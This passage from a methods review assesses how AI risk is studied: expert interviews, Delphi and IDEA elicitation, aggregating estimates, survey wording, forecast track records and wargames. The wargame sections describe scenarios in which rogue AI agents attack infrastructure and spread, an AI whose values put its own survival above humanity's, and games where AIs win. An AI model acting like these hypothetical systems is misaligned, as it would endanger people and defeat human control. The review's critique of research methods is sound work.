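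Readers should be more cautious about the numbers. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the team had invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on related subjects. If only 40% of the 157 who did not take part held that view, the share among everyone invited would be about 45%, not 80%. The totals also depend on how the team coded the answers. In the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems for internal use. In the results, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, 6 had mixed views and 4 expected public release. The two counts may rest on slightly different questions, but anyone who quotes one should know about both.

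One author did the inductive coding alone. The team recorded the calls on Google Meet and used Anthropic's Claude to sort the anonymised transcripts by opinion. Since the participants included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, some may not have wanted their employer's product, or a competitor's, to handle their words. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by transcribing their recordings with a private system hosted by RAND, and later deleted all identifiable data. Consent forms should name every outside service that will handle interview data.

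### Chinese laboratories and officials

Field and colleagues defined "frontier AI company" as one of five firms, none of them Chinese. Their evidence on Chinese opinion came from participants who knew Chinese research communities, and they call their international comparisons speculative. Methodological advice is also limited. Li (2022), in *How to tackle variations in elite interviews*, notes that most writing on elite interviews is confined to English-speaking countries.

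Interviewees in China may also face greater risks. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. That phrase is vague enough to make an ordinary question about computing power seem dangerous. Researchers can limit their questions to published work, interview in Chinese and work with Chinese co-authors, who can judge which questions are safe. They can also use technical papers, job advertisements, draft standards and officials' speeches, although these reveal little about private disagreements. An author who describes what "Chinese laboratories think" should say how many interviewees work at one.

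## Expert surveys and structured elicitation

Interviews can explain why experts disagree, but a minister deciding whether to require security tests may also need a number, such as the probability that hackers using AI will cause a blackout. If no records or experiments can supply it, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from experts. How useful the result is to a policymaker depends on who answered, how the researchers worded the question and how they combined the answers.

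### Four ways to ask

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymised answers and may revise their own, whereas people taking an ordinary survey answer once and alone. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher's argument can influence the group as much as a famous professor's.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi study in which the experts also talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run one. The name stands for its four steps:

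1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the background evidence, then makes a first estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** The group compares estimates and reasons with the help of a facilitator. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second estimate, again alone.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

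To reduce overconfidence, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts give the lowest plausible value for each quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Researchers need to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them, because one expert may be 60% confident and another 90%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range from 20% to 45% and 60% confidence. A rough conversion to 90% confidence stretches each side of the range by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives 15% to 52.5%.

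A forecasting panel answers questions about events whose outcomes will become known, so the organisers can score its members' forecasts. Panels often include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

| Method | Most useful for | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Showing how opinion varies across a large field | People who misread a question never find out |
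| Delphi study | Many related questions and scattered experts | Answers may drift towards the group without new evidence |
| IDEA protocol | A few difficult quantities | Panels are small, and discussion can pull a group one way |
| Forecasting panel | Tracking changes of mind and measuring accuracy | The questions with early answers may not be the important ones |

Researchers also have to decide whose judgement to seek. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considered specialists the most valid source but noted that few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but it is still an open question whether they, or AI models playing the part of experts, can judge how much an AI model would help with one technical step of a cyberattack.

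### Combining the answers

A group of experts can settle on a single figure by talking until they agree, or researchers can calculate one from their individual estimates, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains. The choice of formula can matter a great deal. If five experts put the probability of an event at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 19.2% and the median is 10%.

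Another option is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the five experts' odds are 1/99, 1/19, 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. Multiplying these and taking the fifth root gives odds of about 0.117, and converting back to a probability gives 0.117 ÷ 1.117, or about 10.5%.

The similarity to the median is a coincidence. The three methods react very differently when one expert changes an answer:

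| Method | Original five | If the 1% were 0.01% | If the 60% were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 19.0% | 11.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.6% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate. It suits an expected-loss calculation if the researcher thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to an expert who is nearly certain that something won't happen, which is sensible only if that expert has good grounds for being so certain. The median ignores how extreme the outliers are, even if an expert who gave one of them knows something the others don't.

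If a regulator would act above 15%, then of the three methods, only the mean of the original estimates supports action. Researchers should therefore choose the method before they see the estimates, and publish the individual estimates so that readers can try the other methods.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 types of risk from the AI Risk Repository's classification. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people from its own database and through participants' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. It also recruited through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, but couldn't calculate a response rate for either of these routes.

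As with Field and colleagues' interviews, including the views of people who did not take part could change the averages considerably. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and anonymised comments. The form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but also made it easier to leave an answer unchanged. Participants rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Differences in ratings between two risks may therefore partly reflect differences between the people who rated them.

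For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five risks with the highest severity scores, that average ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons. Those five scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

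The result depends heavily on the definition of "catastrophic". A harm qualified if it caused more than 1 million deaths or at least $100bn in financial losses, or if it reached the top level in any of eight other areas, such as privacy or democracy. The threshold for deaths is much higher than the one for financial losses. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10m, which would make a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

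The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths. The team raised it from $10bn to $100bn after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more than $10bn of damage a year. If an expert added up the damage over several years, fraud costing $20bn a year would reach $100bn in five years without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. It would therefore be wrong to report that experts see a 21.5% chance of AI's dangerous capabilities killing a million people.

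The revised scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial losses end at $10bn and "catastrophic" ones start at $100bn, so the $50bn blackout from the earlier example belongs to neither level.

The 24 probabilities also can't be added together. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but if they always happened together it would be only 10%. The study did not cover combinations of risks, and its categories overlap. An attack with a biological weapon designed by AI, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A race between developers is also a cause of other risks on the list.

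Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which in one tournament required about 800 million deaths. The choice of participants probably matters too, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and these specialists were rating the dangers they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose standard, since 2% and 15% are also within an order of magnitude of each other.

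The averages may also hide a wide spread. The study reports means, which a few high answers can raise, and reports that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. It tested for consensus only on questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and the published rule for consensus is inconsistent. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median. The share that also had to match the median exactly is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. The data are public, so readers can calculate medians and apply either rule.

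The experts also considered a future with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. The team kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. The fall shows that experts think the risks can be reduced, but it is not an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

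The study's evidence is stronger on who should act. For most risks, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI had a high or primary responsibility to act, and they rated governments and regulators similarly. Assigning responsibility is partly a normative judgement, and only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

### What a panel of seven can show

An early attempt to connect AI test results to real harm shows how fragile estimates from a small panel can be. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The workshop used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much an AI model would help a criminal group create malware to attack a large company. For each of five hacking tasks from the Cybench test,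 experts estimated the group's chance of success, assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve.

The experts used a baseline of 25%, which was the chance without AI that professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The lower range is for models from 2024 and should not be applied to current ones.

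The team invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through, so seven completed the estimates. The team then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The published table contains only five people's figures for the three hardest tasks.

The discussion corrected some errors. One participant first estimated a 75% chance of success with help from a model that could solve only the easiest task, then lowered the estimate to 30%. But the experts worked in two groups, and each developed its own view. Group A thought a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real attacks were much messier than isolated puzzles. For the hardest task, the three people in Group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in Group B said 38%.

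The mean of those five figures is about 58%, a view that none of the five people held. The median is 70%, but it would have been 54% if any one member of Group A had been absent. The estimates weren't fully independent, since people had heard the arguments in their own group. On the second-hardest task, for instance, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. The reason for the split is the most useful finding, because a trial in which people attempt a realistic attack with and without AI could help show which group was right.

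The format had other weaknesses. Experts had 15 minutes for each task, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each one because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Experts also asked how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had, details the question should have specified.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's later work, which changed much of this. Experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time, over weeks or months, and superforecasters led the discussion between rounds. The experts also gave ranges and confidence levels. The questions now covered the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the damage and the chance of success at each step, and used tasks from two tests instead of one.

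The panel was still small, as only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Each had to consider 50 combinations of a risk factor and a test task, which meant giving 200 numbers per round in the IDEA format. This was so much work that the human panel covered only one of the nine attack scenarios, and the team used AI models as simulated experts to extend the estimates to the other eight.

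The experts' individual answers contained mistakes that a simple average would have hidden. One expert's estimate for a risk factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and a policy brief that quotes the numbers should repeat that advice.

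### How wording changes the answer

Question wording can affect survey results even when the sample is large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

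Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Some people dispute that the two questions mean the same thing, and respondents may have thought that occupations include responsibilities that a list of tasks leaves out. Either way, a policymaker who saw only the 2047 figure would get a very different impression from one who saw only the 2116 figure.

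The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. People find very small probabilities hard to express, so researchers should be especially wary of relying on any single format when they ask about rare disasters.

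FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that this was far too much progress for the lowest option. Respondents might take the slow scenario as a hint about what was realistic, an effect called anchoring.

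One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so the slow option also covered anything slower. Some panel members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply weakens the claim that the scenario was extreme, but people who disagree about what AI can do today may choose different scenarios even if they expect the same amount of progress. Asking separately about current abilities would have avoided this problem. Giving a random half of the panel a version with a slower option would have shown whether anchoring mattered.

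The post's other objection led to a correction. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could give that answer either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority for it, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

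The report's author defended the method, partly because it lets organisers reward accurate answers to questions that have no objective result. After further criticism from another forum user, titotal, FRI changed the wording to match the question the experts had been asked. By 2 December 2025, both the report and its announcement described the same responses as showing that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

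### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Researchers can test some forecasts by waiting. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Waiting isn't practical for AI catastrophes because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the purpose of estimating such risks is to prevent the events that would test the estimates. Forecasts about AI progress are easier to check.

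The largest test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. AI progress was faster than most participants expected, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened:

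| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95, the experts' 8.6% about 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

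Surprises of this kind are a poor test of forecasters on their own, because someone who gave every event a 90% chance would do well on them. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

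Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. It helped these rules that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or figures that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Anyone commissioning an expert forecast should therefore also ask for a trend line and the experts' reasons for departing from it.

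LEAP has produced similar surprises. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, but AI still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

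In April and May 2026, the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

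The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The question asked directly for the probability of a majority, which avoided the earlier ambiguity.

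Panel members also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% success. The length at 80% success is shorter, but the panel's forecasts for the end of the year were probably too low again. For eight-hour tasks, the median date was 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts, so superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this question.

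These are individual comparisons, and neither LEAP summary gives an overall accuracy score. Even with such a score, readers might not know whose forecasts about catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

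## Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame, people play states, firms or agencies and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. A tabletop exercise is usually a short game that consists mostly of discussion. Prussian officers developed wargames in the late 18th century to teach strategy. Researchers use them to study questions that forecasting panels are less useful for answering. For example, a panel can estimate how likely hackers using AI are to cause a blackout, but a wargame is more useful for finding out what ministers would need to know on the morning of the blackout, or which of their orders would conflict.

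### Four forms and their uses

In a seminar discussion, a facilitator presents a scenario and the players talk through what to do. The organisers normally write any later events in advance.

In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and argues that it would succeed, opponents argue that it would fail, and an umpire sets the odds based on the arguments. Suppose the energy minister orders power companies to disconnect every AI agent from the grid. The player representing the companies objects that nobody has a full list of the agents. The umpire rules that the order works on a roll of 8 or more with two dice, which is a 42% chance.

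In an adjudicated wargame, an umpire decides the outcome of each move, and the next round starts from that outcome. The umpire may use fixed rules, a computer model or personal judgement. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on language models in wargames. In the games they describe as most open-ended, players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes.

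In an experimental wargame, many teams play the same game while the researchers vary the conditions.

| Form | Most useful for | Poor at showing |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar discussion | Finding overlooked options, training officials | Whether an option would work |
| Matrix game | Finding options and objections where no agreed rules exist | How likely an outcome is in reality |
| Adjudicated wargame | Testing a plan against opponents who react | Effects that the umpire doesn't understand |
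| Experimental wargame | Measuring how conditions change behaviour | How a long crisis develops, since teams must face the same events |

One game rarely serves two of these purposes well. For example, a good facilitator helps a group that gets stuck in a training game, but the same help in an experiment would spoil the comparison between groups.

### Design choices that can decide the result

If a government runs a wargame to test its plan for ordering a company to shut down a dangerous model, the organisers should first decide what would count as failure, such as the model still running after six hours. Otherwise they can call almost any game a success.

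A game's findings depend on which roles it includes. If nobody plays the company's lawyers, nobody will challenge the order, and the game will miss what may be the plan's weakest point. The scenario writer also decides when the crisis starts, who is ahead and what the technology can do. A scenario that starts an hour before disaster will make slow measures such as treaties look useless.

Players should know only what their characters would know. If everyone gets the same accurate briefing, the game leaves out the confusion that ruins many real plans.

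Adjudication can change the result without anyone noticing. In the blackout example, an umpire who required a 6 instead of an 8 would raise the order's chance of success from 42% to 72%, even if the players made the same arguments. An umpire who privately thinks the government is incompetent may set harder targets for it throughout the game.

A single run can expose a gap in a plan, but finding out how common a problem is takes many runs. Having players write down their decisions and reasons before the group talks improves the record, because notes of a discussion tend to reflect the views of whoever spoke most. In the debrief, players explain their choices and say what seemed unrealistic, so organisers can learn whether a surprising move was a strategy or a misunderstanding of the rules.

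### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Teams represent states, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, games last about four hours and have 4 to 12 players, with surveys before and after. The game has had five versions for different audiences, including an online one and an educational board game.

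Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe and that companies' interests are hard to align with those of states. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain.

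Forty-three games is a lot for this field, but facilitators' experience is weaker evidence than a coded record of each game, because people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Avin also helped to create the game. Since the designers cast the players as rivals developing a powerful technology, some racing was almost certain.

Axios made a stronger claim in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The games can show how such a race might go wrong, but they can't validate a prediction that it will.

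### RAND's crisis exercises

The RAND Corporation runs a series of two-hour exercises called Infinite Potential, about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these games in detail. Players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

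The four games had 50 players in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely, from one official and 11 analysts (nine of them junior) in the third game to 11 officials and no analysts in the last.

The players struggled mainly because the right response depended on who was responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for military moves around Taiwan, but a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly do both. Players therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack, and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

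The scenario writers built part of this result into the exercise by hiding the attacker's identity, so players were bound to ask for it. It was less obvious that the responses would obstruct each other, and that finding is more useful to someone writing a crisis plan.

Other features of the design limit what the games can show. The second turn was the same whatever players decided in the first, so nobody could learn whether a decision would have helped. The team also slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs.

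Notetakers were told to look for "capabilities" and "playbooks" that players wanted, including ones they only implied. The list has seven main capabilities and five playbooks, ranging from backup systems for food and finance to rules for fighting an AI. Players did not have to fund any of them from a fixed budget, so the list is evidence of what they wanted but weak evidence of what deserves funding.

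Smith and colleagues report how common most of the ideas were among players. For example, all four groups wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, but only one raised the need for communications that the AI could not have compromised. In two games, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

Reports on other scenarios have a similar structure. In the game described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players also diagnosed a crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities that include biological surveillance and early warning. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), combines 26 games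 about economic disruption and lists what participants "believe necessary". That wording is accurate, but shortening it to "necessary" in a briefing would present participants' opinions as a finding.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND's European branch ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Such exercises are useful as training even if they produce no new findings, because the same officials may have to handle a real incident.

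### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. According to its *About Us* page, past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that is better than any human at programming and China has stolen a copy.

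The number of games is unclear. The same page mentions "over 30 iterations" but says "more than a dozen" exercises informed the scenario, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* refers to about 25. The counts may come from different dates, and a published list of games would show whether they do.

The project describes the outcomes in words only. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't.

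Several of these outcomes come largely from the design. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so superintelligence was likely unless players stopped it. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that would put its own survival above humanity's good. If a misaligned AI appears in half the games, that may only reflect the odds the designers gave the dice. The cyberattacks are also unsurprising, because the starting position already includes a major theft by China.

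The umpire's judgement matters too. A player who commented on the forum post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* wanted to trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but found that the umpire had limited time to improvise rulings. The player felt they had learned about as much from a different game that lasted an hour and a half.

Changing one role in a wargame can reverse the outcome. In one version of the AI Futures exercise, an unusually competent American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. When China's government had those qualities instead, the AIs won easily. According to a participant in both games, China had too little computing power and influence to push a deal through. But the second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China's player could have been bolder. With only one run of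 each version, researchers can't tell which of these explains the different result.

These games also inform policy advice. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, cites tabletop exercises among its sources. Games run by the same team are useful for finding flaws in such a plan but are weak evidence that it would work. To test whether it would, people who doubt the plan should write the scenario and umpire the game.

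### An experiment with 48 teams

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams, enough to compare conditions. The teams advised a fictional US president in a crisis near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the researchers randomly varied whether China sought to escalate or to keep the status quo.

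As in RAND's exercises, the first move did not affect the second. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised. Here the script had a clear purpose, because the teams had to face the same events to be comparable.

China's behaviour changed the experts' choices. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. If the teams were split evenly between conditions, each comparison was between two groups of 24. When about half of all teams choose an action, groups of that size must differ by roughly 28 percentage points to reach significance, so a real difference of 15 points would probably have gone undetected.

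The team then had three OpenAI models simulate the same game, 80 times each. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could still be statistically insignificant.

Counting matches also treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. A single model simulated each team's whole discussion, and these discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Even describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

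Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Newer work has tried other uses. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, an AI played Russia in an Arctic wargame with NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged how plausible its behaviour was, and agreed on some points but not others. The study relied on their judgement in place of real Russian officials, so an AI that matched Western expectations of Russia might have been rated highly. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), from a joint project of the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel, describes games in which people play alongside or against AI characters. Judging whether a character is plausible or useful is easier than repeating the 2024 comparison,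 but it doesn't show whether AI players can replace human ones.

### What ten games can show

Suppose researchers run ten games and none ends in war. If the true rate of war in the game is *p*, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no wars is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

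Ten peaceful games therefore can't rule out a war in every fourth game. The limit falls slowly as the number of games rises:

| Independent games, none with the outcome | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

Rates estimated from small counts are just as uncertain when the outcome does occur. If the "few" AI Futures games that ended in a world war were 3 out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

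But games are seldom independent. Returning players bring lessons from their last game, and a facilitator may steer every group the same way. Suppose two facilitators run five games each, and the correlation between outcomes under the same facilitator is 0.3. A standard approximation divides the number of games by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the ten games provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. The limit rises from 26% to about 48%. Repeated runs of one AI model raise a similar problem, since 80 simulated teams are not equivalent to 80 separate groups of people.

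A larger sample improves only the estimate of how often something happens in that game with those players. It can't correct a scenario that is wrong about the world.

### Strategic dynamics or only the players?

People who run these games argue that they reveal how one side's moves shape the other's. Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. An analyst working alone tends to assume that every actor will make the moves the analyst considers sensible, but opponents in a game have their own goals and need not make those moves. When agreements come under strain in game after game with different players, the quirks of one group can't easily explain it.

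A sceptic would argue that the games show only how their players and designers think. Many players already work on AI policy, none of them risks losing a real war or election, and people who are told they are in a race usually compete.

The sceptic's objection is much stronger against claims about frequency than against claims that something can happen. If the company's lawyers block the shutdown order in one game, the government has learned of a possible gap in its plan, even if the players were unusual, and its own lawyers can check the statute. But a claim about frequency, such as "agreements between rivals usually collapse", needs a result that holds with different players, umpires and scenario writers. A fair test would give the same question to two design teams that expect different answers. If agreements collapsed in both teams' games, the designers' expectations would be a less likely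 explanation.

Better reporting would help readers judge a game's results. Organisers should publish the scenario, the role briefings, the rules and any changes made between runs. They should report how many games they ran, including pilots and abandoned ones, how they recruited players and how many people played more than once. For each main outcome, they should state how many games it occurred in and whether it resulted from the script, the dice, the umpire or the players' choices. They could also have two umpires rule separately on the same written moves and report how often the two agreed.

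RAND's report does some of this by breaking down the players and acknowledging that the scenario changed. Smith and colleagues also usefully suggest rerunning the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly. If those players still can't agree on a response, faster attribution helps less than the first four groups believed.

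## Technical feasibility studies

A technical feasibility study assesses whether a proposed rule or safeguard would work with present or near-term technology, and at what cost. A good study also establishes who would do the work, how anyone would check it and how soon it could start. In RAND's robot insurgency games, for example, players wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised. A wargame can show that officials would give such an order, but a feasibility study is needed to determine whether engineers could carry it out.

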